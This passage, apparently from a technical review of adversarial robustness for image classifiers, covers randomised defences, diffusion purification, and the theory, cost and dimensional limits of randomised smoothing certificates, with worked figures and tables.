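Retraining moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to match the shifted data, which changes the share to Φ((1 − ε)/s) / Φ(1/s). A majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining noise and restores the original classifier. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive | Accuracy under attack |
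|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, boundary moved | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, boundary moved, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the surviving share, which rises when noise is added and falls back as the classifier adapts. The defence looks worse when judged by accuracy under attack, the product of the other two columns. In this example, that accuracy is never higher than with no defence, because the noise causes more errors than it prevents. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the apparent robustness of real defences to errors the randomness introduces.

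The model has one dimension and a single boundary point, so averaging has no irregularities to smooth out, and the model is a poor guide to how much protection smoothing can give a deep network. But their experiments on Imagenette mostly agreed with it. With up to six BaRT transformations, retraining brought clean accuracy back above 90% and raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, attacks aiming for a chosen wrong class almost always failed before retraining and succeeded much more often afterwards, but the noise kept some of its effect. Some of this remaining effect may be the modest gain that training with noise gives on its own.

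### Attackers who can only submit images

One argument for these defences is that many real attackers can't compute gradients. They can only submit images and see the outputs, so they have to infer a useful direction from small differences between outputs, which randomness hides. If a small step changes a score by Δ and the random draw typically changes it by s, the attacker needs roughly (s/Δ)² queries to detect the effect of the step. Gao and colleagues accept that this makes attacks harder for someone with few queries. With more queries, an attacker may work out which transformations the defender uses and do the averaging on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the set of transformations.

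Randomness also lets such an attacker succeed without searching. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until the network gets it wrong. If the network is right with probability p on each attempt, it is right on all N attempts with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.99 and N = 100, this probability is 37%.

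A network that reuses the same noise for every prediction has the same average accuracy on a single attempt as one that draws fresh noise each time. But an attacker gains nothing by repeating an attempt, because the network gives the same answer for the same image every time. This advantage holds only on average, since the fixed noise may cause the network to misclassify some images. On CIFAR-10, a majority vote with fresh noise became less accurate than the fixed-noise version as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 noisy copies per vote.

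Voting over more copies reduces the problem by pushing p towards 0 or 1, but it also makes the network's answer more predictable, which undermines the original reason for randomising. Repeated attempts help an attacker who needs only one success, such as someone trying to get an image past an upload filter, but not one who has a single chance.

### Adding adversarial training

Xie and colleagues also combined randomness with adversarial training for the 2017 contest. Their defence kept 86.1% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack on 21 patterns, but that attack design later proved too weak to test the random steps alone.

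Sitawarin and colleagues tested a combination using 50 steps of their stronger attack during training:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 under attack | Imagenette under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 29.9% | 6.3% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 41.3% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues' method) | 45.3% | 37.1% |

The combination keeps a gain on CIFAR-10, but adversarial training alone is more robust on both benchmarks. On Imagenette the combined network had much higher clean accuracy, 88.8% against 78.3%, so part of the difference in robustness is a trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack used in training, because fifty steps are too few to find strong perturbations through so much randomness and a thousand would take too much computation. If they are right, the randomness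 hinders the defender's training as well as the attacker's search.

### Purifying the image with a diffusion model

DiffPure, a defence from 2022, adds noise that is meant to drown out the adversarial perturbation. It then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noisy images back into clean ones, which should restore what the classifier needs. PixelDefend, an earlier purifier that used a different generative model, had a reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9% and found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

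DiffPure held up better when Lucas and colleagues attacked it with AutoAttack's version of PGD. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88% with fresh noise and 67% when every run used the same noise. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. Alternating between just two fixed noise patterns gave 83%, and three gave the full 88%, so the 21-point gain requires little unpredictability. An attacker could easily compute the gradient for all three patterns and average them. The 88% may therefore largely reflect how changing noise disrupts PGD, and a better-adapted attack might bring it down considerably. Such attacks take a lot of computation because each gradient has to pass through the whole denoising process.

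## How randomised smoothing turns noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, takes a majority vote over the network's predictions, and uses the vote to calculate a certified radius. Liu and colleagues had similarly averaged a network's predictions over noisy runs, but did not prove how much protection this gave.

### The vote and its certified radius

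Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. Add Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image x, record the class that f predicts, and repeat with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + ξ) = c )

Let pA be the probability of the winning class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every perturbed image x + δ with an ℓ2 size ‖δ‖ below

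R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. Someone who knows only pA can assume the worst case, pB = 1 − pA, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 3 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. The noise is far larger, with an ℓ2 size of about 194 on ImageNet.

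The radius grows with σ as long as the vote stays the same, but heavier noise hides more of the image and makes the vote less decisive. The best σ therefore depends on the radius being certified.

The theorem guarantees only that the base network f's most frequent prediction over noisy copies of the image stays the same, so the defender has to run this vote for every prediction. An attacker may still find a tiny perturbation that makes f misclassify the clean image. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. Earlier defences fell to attacks that followed the gradient of the average over noise, but here the proof covers that average itself.

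### The first version, from differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first guarantee of this kind. Differential privacy is a property of randomised computations on databases: changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their network's random output A then satisfies, for every set S of possible outputs and every perturbed image x′ within the limit,

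P( A(x) in S ) ≤ eᵃ · P( A(x′) in S ) + b

where a and b are small when the noise is heavy compared with the perturbation. The average score of each class obeys the same inequality. The prediction therefore can't change if

average score of the winner > e²ᵃ · (average score of the runner-up) + (1 + eᵃ) · b

One factor of eᵃ accounts for how far the winning class's score can fall, and the other for how far the runner-up's can rise. The method, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to run on a full-size ImageNet network. It can also add the noise after an early layer, provided the layers before that point can't magnify a change in the input too much.

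The bound is valid but loose. With the standard noise formula from differential privacy, σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9 certify a radius of about 0.2, less than a third of the 0.64 that Cohen and colleagues' formula gives for the same values. Li and colleagues had already improved the bound in 2018 with tools from information theory.

### The worst possible base classifier

When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the base classifier f assigns class A to a share pA of the original cloud. They then find the classifier with that property that would be easiest to fool, meaning the one that assigns A to the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

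Such a classifier should assign A to points that are common in the original cloud but rare in the shifted one. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore assigns A to everything up to some cut-off in that direction and another class to everything beyond it. Its class-A region is a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (Statisticians use the same reasoning, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to find the best test between two hypotheses.)

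Since the half-space has to contain a share pA of the original cloud, its boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ reduces the share of A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The worst-case winning share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, it falls from 90% to 78% at a distance of 0.25, 61% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.64. With more than two classes, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ), by the same argument. Setting the two shares equal gives the formula for R.

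No method that uses only pA and pB can certify a larger radius, because the half-space is a base classifier consistent with those values, and its vote changes just beyond R. For a linear base classifier, the vote matches the classifier's own answers, and R equals the distance to the decision boundary.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression, σΦ⁻¹(pA) with μ = 1 − pA, to estimate the distance to the boundary from error rates in noise. Their estimate relied on the boundary being nearly flat, but for the vote this distance is a guaranteed minimum whatever the boundary's shape.

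### Smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius from how fast the vote can change. Let h be any function of the image with values between 0 and 1, such as a function that equals 1 when f predicts class A and 0 otherwise. Its average over the noise, p(x), is then the vote share of class A. The slope of p in a direction u of length 1 is

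(1/σ) · E[ h(x + σz) · (z·u) ]

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The formula contains the values of h but not its gradient, so it doesn't matter how steep the base network is or whether its answer jumps.

For a given vote share p, the slope is largest when h equals 1 exactly where z·u is highest, which is again a half-space. The maximum is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The two bell-curve factors cancel and leave at most 1/σ:

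| Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x)) | ≤ ‖δ‖/σ

So Φ⁻¹ of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base network. A perturbation δ can lower the winning class's value by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, so their order can't change until ‖δ‖ reaches R. This is the usual Lipschitz certificate, a margin divided by twice the Lipschitz constant, with the margin measured on the Φ⁻¹ scale. Smoothing is therefore a Lipschitz constraint, imposed by averaging the network's output and not by restricting its weights.

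The Φ⁻¹ scale gives a much larger certified radius when the vote is decisive. Salman and colleagues also derived a Lipschitz constant for the vote share itself, √(2/π)/σ, but it certifies a radius of at most 0.63σ, even when every noisy copy gets the same answer. The radius is limited because a single constant has to allow for the steepest slope everywhere, although the share can change quickly only when it is near one half.

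### Estimating the vote by sampling

For a deep network, nobody can calculate pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with this procedure:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes k for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on pA that is too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
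4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Fresh copies are needed because a class may win the first round partly by luck, and reusing those votes to estimate its share would then give too high a figure.

The usual confidence bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of p at which k or more votes out of n would have a probability of exactly α. To reach a bound of 0.9, and so a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5, the candidate needs about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes. When the vote is unanimous, the bound solves pⁿ = α, so the largest radius the procedure can ever return is

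R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, that is about 3.8σ. The radius depends on the number of copies as follows, for σ = 0.5 and the same α:

| Noisy copies | Radius with 90% of the votes | Radius with all the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

When 90% of the noisy copies receive the same label, adding more copies soon stops increasing the certified radius because the 10% that disagree limit it, whereas when the vote is unanimous, the limit comes from the number of copies. This is why certified accuracy in published plots declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops suddenly to zero at R_max. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, no radius beyond 0.95 can be certified.

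The failure probability α applies to each image separately, so running the procedure on 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Lowering α to one in a million for greater confidence reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy hardly depends on α.

Making a prediction without a radius takes far fewer copies. The system tests whether the most frequent class is significantly ahead of the runner-up and abstains if it isn't. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was 65% accurate at σ = 0.25. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

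An attacker can make the system abstain even inside the certified radius. In the running example, a perturbation of size 0.5 can reduce the winning share to 61%. The ideal vote still gives the right answer, but 61 votes against 39 aren't enough for a test at the 0.001 level, so a system that draws 100 copies would abstain. With 1,000 copies it would usually answer. A defender can also certify a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

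### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network that has only seen clean images usually fails in heavy noise, and its vote then certifies very little. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on images with the same σ that they used for the vote. On its own, this training protects a network only slightly, but it makes the vote more decisive. Their ImageNet results, with the best σ they tried for each radius, were:

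| σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Each σ requires a separately trained network, so no single classifier achieves the whole column of certified accuracies.

Salman and colleagues improved on this with adversarial training aimed at the vote. Let F(x) be the probability that the base network gives to the correct class. Their attack looks for a perturbation that maximises

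−log E[ F(x + δ + ξ) ]

An earlier attack had maximised the average of −log F instead, and Cohen and colleagues found it ineffective. Taking the logarithm before averaging gives great weight to noisy copies that the network already gets wrong. Suppose two copies have correct-class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. Lowering the 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average loss by 1.15 but reduces the average probability by less than 0.005, so it barely affects the vote.

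During training, Salman and colleagues estimated the average from one to eight noisy copies, then updated the weights on noisy copies of the attacked image. Using a heuristic attack doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the certificate depends on the finished network's vote, not how it was trained. Attacking the base network alone, as in ordinary adversarial training, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

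On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the best networks for each radius had higher certified accuracy than Cohen and colleagues' networks had under attack. The procedure also abstained less often, with the abstention rate at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 falling from 15.2% to 3.3%.

These ℓ2 certificates also imply some ℓ∞ protection. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.435 covers every change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images against changes of that size, compared with about 64% for the best earlier methods. On ImageNet, they certified 38.2%, and the equivalent conversion covered changes of only up to 1/255.

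### Removing the noise before classifying

Because f can be any function, it can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. The vote is then over denoised copies, and the proof applies unchanged. The denoiser doesn't have to be perfect, since its mistakes reduce the number of votes for the correct class but don't invalidate the proof.

Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, built such a denoiser from a learned estimate of q(y), the density of noisy images y. The best guess at the clean image, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is

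y + σ² ∇ log q(y)

which moves the noisy image towards regions where such images are more common. Together with Salman and colleagues' form of adversarial training, this gave certified accuracies on MNIST of 95% at a radius of 1.0 and 81% at 1.5.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) describes a version for classifiers that someone else has trained, in which the defender trains only the denoiser. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, so neither network needed further training. A diffusion model learns to remove noise of many strengths, so the defender can select the strength that matches σ. With a standard high-accuracy classifier, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, which was 14 points above the best earlier result of any kind and 30 points above the 2020 method.

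DiffPure uses the same two components but has no proof of robustness, so a better attack may lower its measured accuracy. No attack can lower the 71% accuracy that Carlini and colleagues certified, but on ImageNet an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of only 0.33/255 per pixel value when the change is spread evenly across the image.

The certified accuracies reported up to 2022 form this series:

| Base classifier | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 |
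|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 61% | 43% | 22% |
| Adversarial training of the vote (Salman and colleagues) | 56% | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| The same with extra training data | – | 81% | 63% | 40% |
| Custom denoiser (*Denoised Smoothing*) | about 41% | – | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71% | – | – | – |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from the best of several networks at each radius, with σ between 0.12 and 1.0. The extra data were either a smaller version of ImageNet, used to pre-train the networks, or 500,000 images that another network had labelled.

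More recent work mostly refines the diffusion approach. Denoisers sometimes turn a noisy picture of one class into a clean picture of another. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to filter out these images and fine-tunes the classifier on the rest. It reports the highest certified accuracy among denoised-smoothing methods at every radius tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

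Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, also use a diffusion denoiser but choose σ separately for each image. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, they report relative gains of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 15.7% at 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and of 8.6% and 17.1% at the same radii on ImageNet. A relative gain of 15.6% would raise a certified accuracy of 50% to about 58%, so progress is steady but smaller than the jump in 2022. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, vary the noise between pixels and report relative gains of up to 182.6% at large radii, where certified accuracy is usually already low.

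### The cost of certification

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would have taken about 64 days, so they certified 500, as did Salman and colleagues. With a sample that small, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little. Newer hardware is faster, but a diffusion denoiser adds a second large network to every run of the classifier.

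Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that most of these runs are unnecessary. They relate the radius and the certified accuracy to the number of copies, and conclude that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number is enough, with minimal loss. The table of radii above broadly supports this for moderately decisive votes. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 lowers the radius of a 90% vote by only about an eighth, but it lowers the radius of a unanimous vote by about a third, so using fewer copies shrinks large radii the most. Other methods set the number of copies for each image during sampling.

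Fewer runs matter even more for the models that Seferis and colleagues have in mind, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Written answers have no fixed list of classes, so a second model first sorts each answer, for example into harmful or harmless, and the vote counts the sorted answers. If this model makes mistakes at a rate e below one half, the observed share q relates to the true share p by

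p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

When q is above one half, p is at least as large as q, so ignoring the second model's mistakes only understates the radius. The formula assumes that this model mislabels harmful answers as harmless as often as the reverse. If it did so more often, q could be too high and the certificate wrong. The guarantee covers only changes to the image, not to the question.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid most runs of the network by approximating most of it with a linear function near the image. They use this function to calculate how the class scores would vary under noise, then draw the votes from that approximate distribution. They report nearly ten times less computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, and higher certified accuracy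 than standard smoothing.

These certificates depend on the quality of the approximation. The confidence bound covers sampling error from the approximate distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. A linear approximation is accurate for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm of about 14 on CIFAR-10 and 97 on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for their method, but Cohen and colleagues' procedure needs no such approximation because it counts the real votes.

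Brau and colleagues see the amount of computation and the remaining chance of a false certificate as serious obstacles to using smoothing in practice. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constraint avoid both because they can certify an image in a single run.

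## Why smoothing certifies only small perturbations

With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, even if the network gives every copy the same label, and using fewer copies does not raise this maximum. Larger radii therefore need heavier noise, and the base classifier has to recognise images through it. The noise has an ℓ2 norm of about σ√d, which on ImageNet is about a hundred times the maximum certified radius. Cohen and colleagues describe the noise as drowning out the adversarial perturbation, but it also drowns out much of the image.

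### More noise, fewer correct answers

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured this conflict on CIFAR-10 with networks that they trained and smoothed at the same σ:

| σ | Average radius, correctly classified images | Average radius, all images | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 68% | 93% |
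| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 55% | 89% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 42% | 82% |
| 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 21% | 73% |
| 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 5% | 53% |
| 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 1% | 41% |

Accuracy falls from about 82% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.0 and 18% at σ = 3.0. These estimates come from dividing the average radius over all images, which counts misclassified images as zero, by the average over correctly classified images. Even for correctly classified images, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 increases the average radius by only a third, because the votes become less decisive. The average over all images peaks at about 0.5, which on CIFAR-10 is a change of 2.3/255 per pixel value when spread evenly.

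Better denoisers raise these figures but have not removed the conflict. With a diffusion denoiser, Sun and colleagues certified fewer CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0 than at σ = 0.5 for every radius up to 1.5. At a radius of 1.0, for example, they certified 19.3% of images with σ = 1.0 and 28.6% with σ = 0.5. The heavier noise did better only from a radius of 1.75 onwards. At 1.75 it certified 7.3% of images, while σ = 0.5 could certify none with the 10,000 copies they used.

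### Shrinking class regions

Mohapatra and colleagues traced part of the loss to the geometry of the vote. Suppose the base classifier assigns class A to a ball of radius ρ and another class to everything outside it. Noisy copies of the image at the centre lie about σ√d from it. Once that distance exceeds ρ, most copies fall outside the ball, so class A loses the vote even at the centre and the smoothed classifier never predicts it.

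All valid images fit in a ball of radius √d/2 around uniform mid-grey. With two classes, Mohapatra and colleagues' theorem implies that a class region confined to this ball disappears by σ = 0.71, whatever the resolution. Networks trained with noise still work at σ = 1.0 because their class regions extend well beyond the valid images, to noisy ones with many pixel values below 0 or above 1. A region that is open on one side, such as a cone, shrinks without disappearing. Its tip retreats in proportion to σ, and a narrower cone retreats faster.

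Smoothing lowers accuracy most on classes that occupy compact regions. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.12, it classified every image of one class correctly and every image of another wrongly. Training on noisy images narrows this gap by enlarging the compact regions, but it doesn't exactly cancel the effect of smoothing. At σ = 1.0, accuracy on cats was still only 22%. Using 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training image raised accuracy on the worst class to 27% or 28%, but using 50 lowered it to 3%. Overall certified accuracy can therefore hide very low accuracy on a single class.

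### Small changes to every pixel value

The conflict is sharpest for ℓ∞ perturbations. An ℓ2 certificate that covers every change of up to ε per pixel value needs a radius of ε√d. Dividing that radius by Φ⁻¹(pA), or by 3.8 for a unanimous vote, gives the σ needed:

| Change to cover | ℓ2 radius needed | σ with a unanimous vote | σ with a 99% vote | σ with a 90% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
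| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

A σ of 4.8 is nearly five times the full brightness range. Reducing that noise to σ = 0.5 would require averaging blocks of more than nine pixels on a side, which leaves an image of about 24 by 24 pixels. The unanimous case leaves about 70 by 70 pixels, but it requires the network to label all 100,000 noisy copies correctly.

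### Other kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give similar guarantees for other norms. The general ℓp norm of a perturbation is

‖δ‖ₚ = ( |δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ )^(1/p)

with ℓ2 as the case p = 2 and ℓ∞ as the limit for very large p. For p = 1 the suspicion was right, since Laplace noise certifies ℓ1 changes well. Above p = 2 it fails.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixel values. For a large family of such distributions, they proved that the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls in proportion to

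1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, because for p ≥ 2 a perturbation of ℓp size ε has ℓ2 size at most ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p), and the ordinary ℓ2 certificate covers it whenever that bound is within the certified ℓ2 radius.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound on the noise needed to certify a fixed radius. The bound holds for any noise distribution, including those with noise correlated between pixels. For at least 99% of pixel values, the variance must grow as d^(1 − 2/p), where d is the number of pixel values. For ℓ∞, this means in proportion to d. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, it must be heavy-tailed, so some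 pixels receive very large changes.

A simplified version of the proof for ℓ∞ starts by assuming that a noise distribution gives a valid certificate for every base classifier whenever the winning class leads the runner-up by more than a share γ of the votes.

1. Shifting the cloud of noise by a permitted perturbation v can change the probability of any region by at most γ. If some region changed by more, one could build a base classifier from it whose vote the perturbation overturns.
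2. Let s² be the average squared noise component along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share 4s²/‖v‖² of the noise lies further than ‖v‖/2 from zero in this direction. When s is small, most of the original cloud lies within that distance and most of the shifted cloud lies outside it. The two probabilities differ by at least 1 − 8s²/‖v‖², and since this can't exceed γ, s² ≥ (1 − γ)‖v‖²/8.
3. The longest permitted perturbations have length ε√d, and at least d/2 of them are at right angles to one another. The squared noise components along these directions add up to no more than the total squared size of the noise. Dividing by d gives an average variance per pixel value of at least (1 − γ)ε²d/16.

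For a vote of 90% against 10% and ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, this requires an average σ of about 0.7, compared with 4.8 for Gaussian noise. So the argument shows how the noise must grow with d, but leaves the constant uncertain by a factor of about seven. Even σ = 0.7 is more than the σ = 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues' classifier had a clean accuracy of 57% on ImageNet. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d, as Salman and colleagues did, is almost the best smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

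### What the ℓ2 bound implies

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, proved an upper limit for ℓ2 itself. It covers every continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about zero:

radius < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹(pA)

Here a share pA of the noise draws are shorter than Ψ⁻¹(pA) (this omits a correction of less than one part in a million). The limit on the certified radius is about 5σ regardless of the dimension, because the length of Gaussian noise is about σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d in the bound. Papers often say that the certified radius shrinks as 1/√d, which is easy to misread. For pA = 0.999 on ImageNet, the limit is 5.03σ, while Cohen and colleagues' formula certifies 3.09σ.

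The certified ℓ2 radius shrinks as 1/√d when the total length of the noise stays fixed while the dimension d grows. Wu and colleagues use σ = 1/√d in their illustration, so the radius shrinks because σ does. At a fixed σ, the radius stays the same but becomes smaller relative to the distances between images, which grow with dimension. For example, replacing every pixel with a 2-by-2 block of copies doubles the ℓ2 distance between any two images.

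The limit is more informative about other kinds of noise, since it implies that no symmetric distribution can certify an ℓ2 radius much larger than the amount by which it typically changes each pixel value. Wu and colleagues also derived an ℓp version for noise that is equally strong in all directions. For Gaussian noise, this limit is about 5σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p), so it depends on dimension in the same way as the earlier result for independent noise. *Completing the Picture* also argues that training on noisy images can ease some of these limits in practice.

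### Whether resolution compensates

All these results depend on the number of pixels but ignore how much information each pixel adds. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging a 224-by-224 image over 4-by-4 blocks gives a 56-by-56 image and divides the noise's standard deviation by four. If a classifier can handle σ = 0.25 at the lower resolution, adding this averaging step lets it handle σ = 1.0 at the higher one. The ℓ2 radius can then grow in proportion to the image's side length, and therefore to √d, so the equivalent ℓ∞ radius need not shrink.

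This does not contradict Blum and colleagues. The noise per pixel value still has to grow with d, but neighbouring pixels are redundant enough that the picture may still be recognisable. Under this argument, the larger image gets only the same ℓ∞ radius as a coarse version of the same picture.

Measured radii grow with resolution, but by less than this argument would allow. With a diffusion denoiser and σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues certified about half of the images out to a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on ImageNet. The radius doubled while √d increased sevenfold, so the equivalent ℓ∞ change fell from 2.3/255 to 0.66/255. Doubling σ on ImageNet reduced certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 52.4% to 37.4%. However, ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and telling similar dog breeds apart may well depend on fine detail that averaging destroys.

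### Certificates that use more information

The standard certificate uses only the vote shares, so it must hold even in the worst case, where all the errors lie beyond a single flat boundary. If the errors instead lie beyond 1,000 flat boundaries at right angles to one another, each 4σ from the image, about 3.1% of noisy copies cross at least one, so the certified radius is about 1.9σ. But an attacker has to move the image almost 4σ to overturn the vote, because moving it toward one boundary brings it no closer to the others.

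*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that the known limits come largely from this missing information. The paper analyses noise drawn uniformly from a ball and class regions shaped like cones. For these regions, the certificate understates the true robustness more when the boundary bends more sharply. For the sharpest cones, the shortfall approaches its maximum as the dimension grows.

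They also devised a test for real networks. If the standard certificate is exact at an image, the share of correct votes must fall as the ball of noise gets larger. On three CIFAR-10 networks, slightly enlarging the ball raised the share for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so those images have more robustness than the certificate guarantees. The test does not measure how much more.

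Their remedy is to measure the votes under several noise distributions and consider only base classifiers that match all the measurements. This changes the certificate but not the predictions or clean accuracy. With enough distributions, the certificate comes as close as desired to the true radius, but the general proof needs a number of distributions that grows exponentially with d. Prior knowledge about the shape of the boundary can greatly reduce this number, though it is hard to see how to get such knowledge for a deep network. The review *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) identifies double sampling randomized smoothing, which adds votes from a second distribution, as the only method up to then with a proof of a possible way around the dimension limits.

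### Splitting the image in two

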